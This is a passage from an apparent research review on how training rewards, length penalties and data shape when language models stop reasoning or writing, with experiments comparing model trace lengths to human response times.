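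Much of this applies to early stops. If long lists always coincided with a cutoff in training, the reward can't distinguish "stop when the cutoff is near" from "stop when the list is long", because both rules receive the same reward. A model with this habit can still be able to continue, as when GPT-4o wrote a much longer analysis after being pressed. Making the model more capable may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a policy that plans better can pursue the wrong goal more competently. Likewise, a model that gets better at writing long lists gains little if the old cue still makes it stop.

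More varied training is the obvious remedy, but it's unclear how much variety is enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game, the reward appeared within a region around the upper right corner, and agents kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. A few uncut lists in the training data might break a stopping habit or barely weaken it.

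"Habit" is a safer word than "goal" for most early stops. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition depends on whether an agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of a fixed device, and Shah and colleagues looked for a non-trivial task that the system performs almost perfectly. Ending a text early meets neither criterion very well, because a fixed device can do it and nothing about it suggests competent pursuit of brevity.

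The harm is usually different too. In one of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent that had learned to follow an expert kept following a saboteur and accumulated penalties, when doing nothing would have scored about zero. Stopping early is more like doing nothing, since the user mostly loses what the model could have added. But an agent that quits halfway through moving a company's files can leave them in a worse state than before it started.

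Langosco and colleagues built the training levels, so they knew the coin had always been at the end. But outsiders can rarely check which cues went with which downsides in a commercial language model's training.

### Can a suitable cost make any stop look rational?

If an early stop counts as rational whenever it would have been optimal under some earlier penalty on reasoning or some earlier set of tasks, a defender of the model can justify many early stops by choosing suitable assumptions. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and one more block of reasoning would have raised the chance of getting it by 30 percentage points. The defender can assume an earlier penalty of 0.35 per block, which makes stopping rational. If the block would have added 60 points, the defender can assume a penalty of 0.65.

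Psychologists raised this objection in the commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. Dobromir Rahnev called the method "overly flexible" for establishing what people are like. A researcher can keep trying different sets of limits, and for most laboratory tasks it isn't hard to find one that makes behavior look nearly rational. Rahnev argued that a claim of rationality needs a model specified in advance, with nothing left to adjust, and that very few papers test such models.

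Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus went further and wrote that, taken to the limit, the claim is meaningless, since "whatever the brain does is constrained by whatever the architecture is". They added that people plainly do make bad trades between effort and results, and gave the example of those who have died taking selfies. Christopher Bates and colleagues had the narrower worry that researchers who appeal to time limits for decisions, storage limits for memory and some other limit for attention can end up with a separate "just-so" story for each.

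Lieder and Griffiths replied that their method was never meant to show that people are rational. They argued that researchers must ground the costs they assume in evidence or test them. If researchers have to estimate a cost from behavior, they should judge the model by whether it predicts other behavior that it wasn't built to explain. They answered Davis and Marcus that a resource-rational strategy is only the best on average over the environment it is adapted to. It will sometimes lead people to decide too hastily and sometimes to overthink, so a handful of bad decisions can't show that a strategy isn't resource-rational.

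This is a good defense of the method, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a particular behavior is rational. Lieder and Griffiths concede that their successes show the assumption is useful, not that it is true. Averaging over an environment also requires the theorist to choose which environment. They suggest, for instance, that human memory may be optimal for the environments in which people evolved rather than for the twenty-first century. That may well be true, but a determined theorist who can choose both the penalty on effort and the environment could call almost any early stop rational.

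The problem is easier in one respect for language models, because developers can look up the length penalty in the training code and keep a record of the training tasks. Nobody can look up what our ancestors lost by spending a moment thinking. For models whose developers publish neither the penalty nor the tasks, the objection is nearly as strong.

### Pinning down the price

Three remedies follow from this exchange, and the most direct is to measure the training penalty and the user's cost without looking at the stops they are meant to explain. The training penalty can be read from the length penalty and the output cap in the training setup. The user's cost is the token bill plus the value of the time spent waiting. If the measured training penalty for a block is 0.05, a model that passes up a gain of 0.30 isn't following the best policy for training, and nobody may raise the penalty to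 0.35 afterwards to justify the stop.

Researchers can check whether a single threshold explains a model's choices, even when no one can measure that threshold. The threshold is the smallest gain in the chance of a right answer that makes another block worthwhile. Each stop implies that the gain from another block was below the threshold, and each decision to continue implies that it was above. If a model stops on algebra problems when another block would add 0.10 to the chance of a right answer, but continues on geometry problems when a block of the same length would add only 0.06, the threshold would have to be above 0.10 for algebra and below 0.06 for geometry, so no single threshold explains both choices.

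Failing this test doesn't prove that a stop is a misgeneralized habit. Training may have penalized effort differently in the two subjects, or the geometry block may have been a necessary step toward a larger gain later, as when finding the first of two signs helps only once the second is known. A policy can also pass the test and still be poorly calibrated, if all its choices reflect one effort penalty that is wrong for the user.

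The most demanding test is to predict how the stopping point moves when the penalty for each block of reasoning changes. Suppose successive blocks on some problem add 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025 to the chance of a right answer. At a penalty of 0.08 per block, the best policy stops after two blocks. At 0.04 it stops after three, and at 0.02 after four. A researcher who inferred the penalty of 0.08 from the first result has no free parameters left when predicting the other two. If the model writes two blocks at all three penalties, its stopping doesn't depend on the penalty, even though the first result matched the best policy.

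The model must be able to detect the change. If a company doubles its price per token and the prompt doesn't mention it, even an ideal policy would behave as before.

### Explaining a model by its training task

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain language models' errors by what training demanded of them. It does not study stopping. Its "teleological approach" uses the problem a system developed to solve to predict where the system will do well or badly. The paper describes that problem by the training task, the training distribution and the model's architecture. For most of a language model's training, the task is to predict the next word of text from the internet.

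They compare the result to human back pain. The mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs, but people walk on two. Similarly, a model that learned to predict likely text should have trouble when the right answer is unlikely text, even on tasks where likelihood doesn't affect which answer is right.

The experiments supported this. One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the message was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The models that could do the task also did better with a shift of 13 places than with a shift of 12. The two are equally hard in principle, but the 13-place version is over 100 times more common online. When GPT-4 struggled, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. It "decoded" one sentence about a university professor as "To be or not to be". McCoy and colleagues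 take this as a sign that an uncertain model falls back on what is common in its training data.

By the same logic, when a prompt gives little indication of how long an answer should be, a model will probably tend to stop near the lengths that were common in training for that kind of text. That would be reasonable on the training distribution but would fail a user who needs a longer answer.

McCoy and colleagues predict only that one thing will be harder for a model than another, and they make no claim about what the model can't do. Claims about stopping are likewise easier to test if they are comparative, such as the claim that a model will stop earlier in one condition than in another.

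They left out the later stages of training, reasoning that next-word prediction makes up most of it. This is a serious omission for stopping, because length penalties and output caps belong to those later stages. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of adding one such stage in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, a follow-up on OpenAI's early reasoning model o1. They found that o1 did much better than earlier models but was still sensitive to probability. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. They concluded that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of optimization that shaped the system.

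The follow-up also found that o1 used far more tokens on the rare task of forming acronyms from the second letter of each word than on the usual first-letter kind, though its accuracy was almost the same (99.9% against 100%). A person would hardly notice a difference in difficulty between the two. So how hard a problem is for a model depends partly on its training data, and any test of whether effort follows difficulty has to allow for that.

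### Four tests of a stopping policy

A researcher can't tell why a model stopped just from seeing that it did. Four tests can narrow down the cause, each by changing something different.

The tracking test compares effort across problems of different difficulty. A good policy uses more computation where it helps more, which isn't quite the same as where the model tends to fail. Extra computation doesn't help on a trivial problem or a hopeless one, so the best policy is brief on both and longest somewhere in between. A model that writes about the same amount whatever the problem is probably following a habit. But a model can pass this test and still have the wrong threshold, the smallest gain for which it keeps working. Suppose one more block adds 0.10 on a middling problem and 0.30 on a harder one. A model with a threshold of 0.15 will work longer on the harder problem, but it will stop too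 early on the middling one for a user whose threshold is 0.05.

Changing the stakes or the budget tests more directly how a model weighs effort against accuracy. The researcher keeps the problem fixed and tells the model that a mistake would have serious consequences, that tokens are scarce, or that several questions share one allowance. A policy calibrated to the user should adjust its effort in the direction the theory predicts and, if the numbers are known, by about the right amount. A policy that doesn't adjust may have learned that such statements didn't affect the reward in training, so ignoring them was optimal there. The test can also show whether a model misjudged its budget. If it finishes the job once it learns how many tokens it can use, it probably stopped earlier because its estimate was wrong.

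Forced continuation measures how much a model loses by stopping. The researcher blocks the end token where the model would have stopped, or adds a word that prompts more work, then compares the new result with the old one. The average improvement, minus the user's price for the extra tokens, estimates the value of the computation the model skipped. The average must cover many stops, including those where the first answer was already right and more thinking might spoil it, because sampling only the failures would make every policy appear to stop too early. A clear gain shows that the stops weren't calibrated and that the model could have done better, but it doesn't show why the model stopped. A lack of gain is harder to interpret, because a model pushed past its usual ending is in an unfamiliar situation and may write worse than one that had learned to continue.

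A researcher can test for a misgeneralized habit by separating the cue from the cutoff, as in the coin example. In the list example, where the cue is length, the researcher would make it clear that no cutoff applies and check whether the model still breaks off long lists. They would also keep the cutoff, disguise the list's length, and check whether the stops disappear. If the stops depend on the cue and not on the cutoff, the habit is misgeneralized.

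It is hard to know which cue a model is responding to. Langosco and colleagues had to run extra experiments to establish that their agent was heading right and not toward the wall at the end of the level, since the two had always gone together. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident, and found that theirs hit it somewhat more often, so the coin had some influence on its behavior. A study of stopping needs the same care, because longer lists are also more tedious, take more compute and are more likely to contain a mistake. The cleanest design is to train a model on a cue chosen in advance, so that the researcher knows exactly what the cue predicted and when it stopped predicting it.

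## What does training teach a model about when to stop?

Researchers who train a model themselves know what its data and rewards favored, so they can observe how it learns when to stop. Training a model to imitate text includes no penalty for length, but reinforcement learning can add one, sometimes by accident.

### Imitation copies the mix of lengths

Imitation trains a model to predict the end token like any other token, regardless of whether a longer answer would have been better. The model therefore scores best on this objective by ending its text about as often as the demonstrators did at the same point.

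*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can learn to give short answers as often as its demonstrations do, even when it can only guess at them. The task was to multiply a string of numbers, each +1 or −1, and give the sign of the product. Some demonstrations brought in one number at a time and wrote down every running product, while others gave only the final answer. Small language models soon learned to write the running products correctly, but they couldn't learn to get the answer in one step, so their short answers were guesses. When a quarter of the demonstrations were long, the models still gave short answers three quarters of the time. They were right 62.5% of the time, which is 25% from long answers plus half of the other 75%.

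The result is worse if the software always picks the most probable token instead of sampling. A long demonstration begins by copying the first number, and a short answer equals that number half the time. If a quarter of the demonstrations are long, then among texts that begin with the first number, long ones account for 0.25 out of 0.25 + 0.375, or 40%, and the other 60% end there. Ending is therefore the most probable next step, so the model always stops. Continuing becomes more probable than ending only when long demonstrations make up more than a third of the data. On strings of 50 numbers with a quarter of the demonstrations long, models still did no better than guessing after almost 13 million examples.

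These models could write out the full working, which would have raised their accuracy from 50% to nearly 100%. They left steps out because most of the demonstrations they were trained on did. In the terms used earlier, this is a mispriced stop, because training gave no credit for the missing steps.

The best-known evidence from full-sized models is now dated. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight chat models for articles of 1,000 to 30,000 words. None wrote much more than 2,000 words, and no output limit had cut them off. Yet GPT-4o produced about 20,000 words when a program had it plan an article and then write it one paragraph at a time.

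To find out why models' responses tend to be short, the LongWriter paper fine-tuned GLM-4-9B on 180,000 chat examples after removing every response above a certain length. With caps of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, the model wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. It had read much longer documents in its earlier training, but this made little difference. Removing the long responses also removed the requests that called for them, so the model may have been unfamiliar with such requests as well as with long answers.

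A small share of longer examples was enough to raise the models' length limit. The 1,000-word cap kept 98% of the data and the 2,000-word cap kept 99.9%, so about 3,400 additional examples doubled the longest output. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 responses of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the training data, existing models began to write outputs of more than 10,000 words.

Later work has partly superseded these findings. *Language Models can Self-Lengthen to Generate Long Texts* (2024) found that most models struggled at about 4,000 words, and again raised this limit by training on longer examples. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) used no long demonstrations. It used reinforcement learning to reward the qualities wanted in a long text, which worked better than fine-tuning on examples. The length of the demonstrations therefore limits how much a model will write if it learns only by imitation, but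 other training can exceed that limit.

It is less clear how short today's demonstrations are. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) describes most standard fine-tuning datasets as consisting mainly of sequences under 4,000 tokens, but cites a 2024 source. The tendency to write short outputs can also outlast the data that caused it because, as Bai and colleagues point out, developers build many datasets from the outputs of existing models, which carry those models' limits.

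### Rewarding right answers makes them longer

Reinforcement learning quickly made long answers more common in the sign-guessing task. In the simplest version, the model answers many questions and is trained further only on its correct answers. Long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. If 25% of answers are long at the start, 40% are long after one round, then 57%, then 73%. Once the share passes one third, which happens in the first round, even always choosing the most probable token produces the full working. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% and the typical answer grew from one token to 50, although the reward did not depend on length. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model made of linear predictors.

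Llama 3.2 3B, a small general-purpose model, showed a similar pattern on school math problems. When only 5% of the demonstrations kept their worked reasoning, the model's accuracy from imitation leveled off below that of a model that had seen reasoning in every demonstration. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap with few samples, and the responses grew longer as it did.

Reinforcement learning can only amplify something the model already does occasionally. In one of the hardest tests, networks were trained to multiply seven-digit numbers on data in which 10% of the examples were long demonstrations. They never mastered the long method, so reinforcement learning had no correct answers to reinforce.

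A reward that counts only correctness doesn't penalize extra tokens within the output limit, even though users may have to wait or pay for them. Models trained with such a reward should therefore stop too late for many users. Developers often add a length penalty to correct this or to keep responses within the limit.

### Putting a price on length

*Magistral* (2025) describes a mild penalty. Its developer, Mistral, gave a response 0.1 for following the required format, another 0.9 for a right answer, and a further 0.1 for using one language throughout. The length penalty was:

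R_length(y) = 0, if |y| ≤ l_max − l_cache

R_length(y) = −0.1 · (|y| − l_max + l_cache) / l_cache, if l_max − l_cache < |y| ≤ l_max

R_length(y) = −0.1, if |y| > l_max

Here |y| is the length of the response, and l_max and l_cache are fixed lengths. The penalty is meant to signal that the hard cutoff is near. It is zero until the response comes within l_cache tokens of l_max, and then each further token lowers the reward slightly, by a total of 0.1 over those l_cache tokens. Since a right answer adds 0.9, using all of them is worthwhile if it raises the chance of being right by more than about 11 percentage points.

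The effect of such a penalty depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. As with DeepSeek-R1, training favors attempts that score above their group's average, and the difference from that average is called the advantage. Ignoring the language bonus, suppose l_max is 10,000 tokens, l_cache is 2,000, and the model writes four attempts.

| Length of attempt | Advantage if all four are right, no penalty | Advantage if all four are right, Magistral's penalty | Advantage if only the longest is right, Magistral's penalty | Advantage if only the longest is right, penalty ten times larger |
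|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | +0.04 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| 7,000 | 0 | +0.04 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| 9,000 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0 | −0.06 | +0.61 | +0.05 |

When all four attempts are right, only the length penalty separates their rewards, so training favors the two shorter ones, which is harmless because they are also right. When only the longest attempt is right, the mild penalty still leaves its reward far above the others. In the same case, with a penalty ten times larger, training reinforces two short wrong answers three times as strongly as the long right one.

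GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method used for DeepSeek-R1, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which can magnify even a mild length penalty. In the second column of advantages, the standard deviation is only about 0.04, so the division turns +0.04 and −0.06 into +0.90 and −1.51. These divided values would be the same if Mistral had made the penalty ten times smaller. On questions the model always gets right, a reward difference of 0.1 for length therefore affects training about as strongly as a difference of 0.9 for correctness does on other questions. The penalty formula alone doesn't show how strongly training discourages length on the questions the model always gets right.

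*Magistral* leaves out this division within groups and rescales over larger batches instead. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the division, so that groups with small differences in reward produce small updates.

GRPO can also favor some lengths even when the reward doesn't depend on length, a bias that Zichen Liu and colleagues identified in 2025. The standard formula divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens each have an advantage of −1, each token contributes −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages the long answer's tokens a tenth as strongly. Among right answers, training reinforces the tokens of short ones more strongly. The formula therefore tends to lengthen answers to questions the model usually fails and shorten answers to those it usually gets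 right.

Mistral removed this unintended length bias by adding up the loss over all the tokens in a group and dividing by the group's total length, which gives every token in the group the same weight.

Rewards based on human preferences can encourage length instead of penalizing it. De Sabbata and colleagues cite work by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, who found that training with models that predict people's preferences leads language models to write longer responses. If extra text earns reward whether or not it helps, the best policy under that reward is to keep writing after the useful part is over.

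De Sabbata and colleagues saw something consistent with this in a preference-trained version of Llama-3.2-3B. It reasoned for an average of 222 tokens on questions that needed reasoning and 221 on questions that didn't. But the model had also been trained to imitate a huge number of written-out solutions, which might explain why the two averages were so close.

### Paying for reasoning by what it adds

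The penalties so far charge for length without asking what the length achieved. De Sabbata and colleagues built a reward that takes this into account, based on the value of computation (VOC). For a question x with right answer y, a reasoning trace z earns:

R(x, y, z) = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

Here π(y | z, x) is the probability that the model gives the right answer after writing the trace, and π(y | x) is the probability without it. l(z) is the number of tokens in the trace, and γ is the penalty per token, set at 0.1.

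Unlike VOC, this reward also counts gains in confidence that don't change the model's choice. If a trace raises the probability of the right answer from 60% to 90%, the reward is log(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, even though the model would have picked that answer anyway. The logarithm also gives more weight to gains on answers that start out improbable. A rise from 1% to 10% yields a reward of 2.30, compared with 0.69 for a rise from 50% to 100%.

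γ = 0.1 looks like a steep penalty per token. If the model starts at 25% on a question with four options, the largest possible gain is log 4, or 1.39, which the penalty cancels after about 14 tokens. By the formula alone, the model should hardly reason on such questions. It still did, because training compared each trace's reward with the average for that question, not with zero. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four traces per question, and the researchers kept those that scored above the average of the four and trained the original model to imitate them.

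So the length penalty, γ per token, only determined which traces the model would copy. Suppose one trace uses 100 tokens and raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 90%, and another uses 60 tokens and raises it to 50%. The longer trace scores higher only if γ is below about 0.015. When answers can be checked, the method allows discarding traces that led to a wrong answer, which limits the damage from a large penalty.

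The researchers trained two Llama models on school science, common sense, math word problems and logical deduction, with 1,024 questions from each. They compared the results with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), an older method that keeps every trace leading to a right answer, regardless of length. They also tested both methods on MMLU-CF, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects that the models hadn't trained on. The accuracy figures are rescaled scores.

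| Model | Training | Accuracy, trained tasks | Tokens | Accuracy, new subjects | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 27.0% | 151 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | VOC-based reward | 50.1% | 171 | 29.5% | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 40.2% | 154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VOC-based reward | 63.5% | 146 | 36.4% | 111 |

On the trained tasks, the new reward cut token use by 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger. The gains in accuracy were within the margin of error. Compared with prompting the untrained models with worked examples, it cut token use by 35% and 42% and raised accuracy by 15 and 7 points.

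Training can make a model write less without making it better at saving tokens on easy questions. A question counted as easy if the model could answer it without reasoning, and hard otherwise. Under the new reward, the smaller model wrote 72 tokens on easy questions and 145 on hard ones, or 50% fewer on easy questions, compared with 34% fewer under STaR. The larger model wrote 36% fewer on easy questions under both methods, so the new reward shortened its reasoning on both kinds of question without making it more selective.

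The larger model also did worse on the new subjects, scoring almost four points below STaR while writing 28% less. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. A stopping policy would also produce this difference if the length penalty suited the training questions but cut off useful reasoning on others.

### A reward that made a coin flip good enough

In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fan, Huang and colleagues ran one of the most direct experiments on what a model loses by stopping. They trained a model that can both draw and inspect pictures. Given a request such as "a red car and an orange potted plant", it draws a picture, inspects it, and then either orders an edit or declares itself done, with a limit of three edits. During training, an automatic checker decided whether each picture met the request.

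They compared two ways of rewarding the decision to stop. Under the first, declaring a wrong picture done subtracted 0.5, and declaring a right one done added nothing beyond the ordinary reward for picture quality. Let c be the probability that the current picture is right, and count only the terms attached to the decision itself:

Stop: −0.5 · (1 − c)

Edit: 0

Stopping breaks even only at c = 1, so the model should stop only when it is certain.

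The second version kept that penalty, added a bonus b for declaring a right picture done, and subtracted 0.5 for editing a picture that was already right:

Stop: b · c − 0.5 · (1 − c)

Edit: −0.5 · c

The two are equal when c = 0.5 / (1 + b). Fan and colleagues give the new break-even point as 0.5, which follows from the two penalties alone, without a bonus. They don't state the size of the bonus, but a positive one would lower the threshold further. With a bonus of 0.5, stopping would be worthwhile at any confidence above one third.

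Both runs trained the same starting model for 500 updates, with the same prompts and random seed. On 553 test requests, accuracy was 82% with the first reward and 79% with the second. The model trained with the second reward failed on 116 requests, and in 112 of those it had declared the picture done when it was wrong.

The model stopped too early because of the training reward, not because it misgeneralized. The test requests were new, but they were of the same six types as the training requests, and each cue meant the same thing in both. The reward made it worthwhile to stop at a level of confidence that would be too low for a user who wants the right picture. That threshold was wrong from the start, and the remedy was to change the reward.

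The confidence at which the model should stop depends on how often its edits help and how often they do harm. Under the first reward, the 500-update model fixed about 61% of the pictures that started out wrong and spoiled about 9% of those that started out right. If those rates hold at every level of confidence, a picture with a 50% chance of being right would have a 76% chance after the edits, so stopping at a confidence of 0.5 would give up a large improvement. For a user who cares only about accuracy, the model should stop at a confidence c of about 0.87, where the expected gain from editing, (1 − c) · 0.61, equals the expected loss, c · 0.09. If the user counts the edits and the waiting as a loss equal to a tenth of a right picture, the stopping point falls to about 0.73.

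By this estimate, the first reward was also wrong, in the opposite direction. Under it, a model should stop only when certain, which means almost never. The model trained on it averaged 3.00 edits per request, the maximum, and kept editing pictures that were already right. The comparison is therefore between a model that never stopped early and one that stopped too readily, and the first happened to lose less.

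Some of the 112 mistakes may have been unrelated to the reward. When the researchers used GPT-5.5 as an outside critic of the untrained model's pictures, it accepted 67 of 163 wrong ones without asking for an edit. A model that misreads a picture can be confident and wrong under any reward. There was also only one run of each version, so the exact size of the three-point difference is uncertain.

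### Learning to stop without learning when

Zhuang and colleagues trained models that choose among fixed options, such as whether to approve, deny or escalate a request, and that write out their reasoning when they are unsure. After the imitation stage, their model with 9 billion parameters often fell into repetitive loops. Only 46% of its reasoning traces ended within the limit of 4,096 tokens. They then applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

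r = S(p₁) − S(p₀) − λ · max(0, length − B)

S measures how good the model's probabilities for the options are, p₀ and p₁ are those probabilities before and after reasoning, and B is the number of tokens the model can use without penalty. Each token beyond B subtracts λ = 0.0001, so exceeding B by 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.1. A trace that ended within eight tokens earned zero, so the model gained nothing by skipping its reasoning.

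94% of the traces finished within the 3,072-token limit. The average trace shrank from 2,494 tokens to 868, while accuracy on held-out questions barely changed, from 80.4% to 80.5%. The model seems to have learned to stop when further reasoning was useless.

A control experiment on an earlier version of the model suggests a simpler explanation, that the length penalty alone may be enough to teach a model to stop. The researchers replaced the reward's decision-quality score with random noise and kept the length penalty. Nearly all traces still ended. The noise favored no particular kind of trace, while the penalty lowered the reward of every overlong one, so traces that ended earned more reward on average whether or not their reasoning had helped. Without the penalty, traces were longer and more of them failed to end. However, the model's stated probabilities became more accurate only when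 the quality score was real.

Much of what the penalty removed was repetition, so users lost little. But a signal that works equally well with random noise can't separate loops from long calculations, and in Zhuang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the allowance determined how much useful reasoning was removed along with the loops. They tested this on DecisionPivot, a set of questions that need explicit computation. Most of the questions come in pairs that differ in one decisive detail, and the model has to answer both correctly.

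| Free allowance (4B model) | Accuracy on held-out training-type questions | Pairs right on DecisionPivot |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| 512 tokens | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| 2,048 tokens | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| 3,072 tokens | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 74.5% | 61.7% |

The smallest allowance appears not to reduce accuracy on questions like those in training, but it lowers accuracy on DecisionPivot by 7.5 points. Even with an allowance of 2,048 tokens, accuracy dropped by 5.9 points on the questions where the model's earlier reasoning had been longest (2,048 to 4,095 tokens), while it rose by 2.5 points on those where the model had written fewer than 512.

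This loss is closer to a misgeneralized stop than the loss in the picture experiment is. Long traces in the training mix were seldom worth continuing, so length was a fair cue to stop. In a calculation with many steps, the trace gets long while further work is still useful. The length penalty may also have been too high, but held-out accuracy on the training mix would not have shown this.

A length penalty's effect also depends on when it is introduced. Tsilivis and colleagues added a third, medium-length kind of demonstration to their multiplication task by skipping about every other running product. For strings of 15 numbers, 10% of the demonstrations were full-length, 10% were medium-length and the rest gave only the answer. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus 0.4 · |y| / 15, where |y| is the response length.

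The penalty made the model both accurate and brief, as intended, when it was applied to a model late in its imitation stage, after 50,000 training steps. Training failed when the penalty was applied to an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The researchers think this happened because the early model hadn't yet learned the medium-length method, so it had no short way to reach the right answer. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning from a checkpoint at 5,000 steps did produce an accurate model, but it wrote nearly everything out in full.

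The reward alone doesn't explain the failure. By the formula, a right answer earns about 0.60 with full working and about 0.79 by the medium method, while a bare guess earns about 0.47 on average. Even a model that knew only the full method would have done better to use it than to guess. But a lucky guess earns 0.97, more than any worked answer, and guesses made up about four fifths of the model's output at the start. The 0.13 advantage of working the problem out may have been too small to detect amid the variation in rewards from guessing. If so, the early model's stopping wasn't optimal even for the reward it was trained on, and someone who knew the reward exactly would still have predicted the wrong behavior.

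## Does the amount of thinking follow the difficulty of the problem?

Outsiders can't see the rewards and data behind most commercial models, so they have to judge a stopping policy by how the model behaves. Checking whether the model thinks longer on harder problems is an easy place to start, because it requires only some problems, a token count and a measure of difficulty. Human response times are a convenient measure because they don't depend on the model. Without an independent measure, a researcher can end up calling a problem hard just because the model wrote a lot about it.

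### Tokens against seconds

The best-known comparison is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues. They gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problem, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' traces. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because a model's speed depends more on the hardware than on its effort, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models. The most demanding problems were the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid.

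Hu and Wang report that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between trace length and human time within a task averaged 0.57, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Across the seven task averages, the correlation was 0.97.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points from very different tasks. Almost any system that writes out its steps will write more for a grid puzzle than for a small sum. The within-task figure is more informative because it compares problems of the same kind, but it leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Problem length can also inflate such correlations, since people take longer to read a long problem and a model may repeat more of it in its trace.

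The pattern also appears outside puzzles. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found that the length of three leading models' reasoning consistently predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions.

But a good average correlation can hide odd exceptions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that R1 writes more on complex tasks but still overthinks some simple questions. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a study in which R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to do a sum and then square the result. The second task includes the first, so it should need at least as much work.

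### Could the model have skipped the trace?

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected that nobody had shown that the extra tokens had any effect. On six of the tasks, they varied the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from no trace to the high effort setting. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, although people take longer over the two-digit sums.

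Their explanation is that harder problems come with longer demonstrations in the training data. A model may reproduce that pattern "rather than allocating additional computation in response to difficulty".

Among other critics, Marin Dujmović compared the case to a bird and a car to argue that similar behavior doesn't imply a similar mechanism. Yueqing Hu suggested that a trace may help the model produce its next words without faithfully recording the computation behind them. According to Hu and Wang's summary of the replies, de Varda and colleagues defended the correlation as a robust fact about what the problems demand, not about how people or models solve them. On this view, a trace's length can be informative even if the trace isn't a faithful record. They also attributed the long traces for trivial sums to a minimum length that models write for any problem.

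The replies reasonably defend the human comparison, but they don't help much with the question of rationality. If a model does just as well without its trace, then under any penalty on tokens the best policy is to write almost nothing, on easy and hard problems alike. Longer traces on harder problems would then waste more tokens, however closely their lengths matched human times. Vankov and colleagues tested only one model, on tasks it could mostly do without a trace, so their result doesn't show that traces are useless in general.

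### An effort setting that hardly changed the effort

To address the dispute, Hu and Wang ran the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles. They reasoned that if the match with human times came only from wordiness, making the models more or less wordy might disrupt it.

The amount of thinking followed problem difficulty about equally closely at every effort setting. The correlation across tasks was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. Within tasks, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.91, but each task's correlation changed little between settings. The statistical test was inconclusive, though. The Bayes factors of 0.41 to 0.43 mean the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting had no effect on the correlation as if it had one, and by convention even moderate evidence requires a ratio of three.

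A more serious problem is that the effort setting hardly changed how much the models wrote. On arithmetic, traces were about as long at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang had explained that a stable match would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. They concluded instead that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training has already fixed how the model divides its effort among problems. They call this a "compiled" policy, like the routine of a skilled worker who no longer thinks about each step.

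That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. Raising a limit that a model never reaches has no effect under any policy, so even a model that weighed whether each further step was worthwhile would write the same amount.

The effect is not weak in every model. *Exstill* (2026) cites DeepSeek's figures for its newer V4.1-Flash model, where raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 increased token use roughly 2.5-fold and lifted the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3%.

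Hu and Wang's stronger evidence comes from comparing easier and harder sums: addition against subtraction, sums with and without carrying, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. The harder version produced longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons. Because the settings barely changed the traces, these are closer to 16 comparisons repeated three times than to 48 separate ones. The result is still hard to reconcile with a model that pads every answer equally. The disagreement with Vankov and colleagues over one-digit and two-digit sums may be partly about the size of the difference, which can be small even if it goes in the same direction nearly every time.

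Carrying reliably slowed people when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words. Likewise, carrying reliably made the larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, write more only when the sum was in digits. Hu and Wang consider this pattern too fine-grained to come from a mere template for wordiness. But working through a sum with a carry takes one more step, so a model that follows the usual method will write more for such sums without making any decision about effort.

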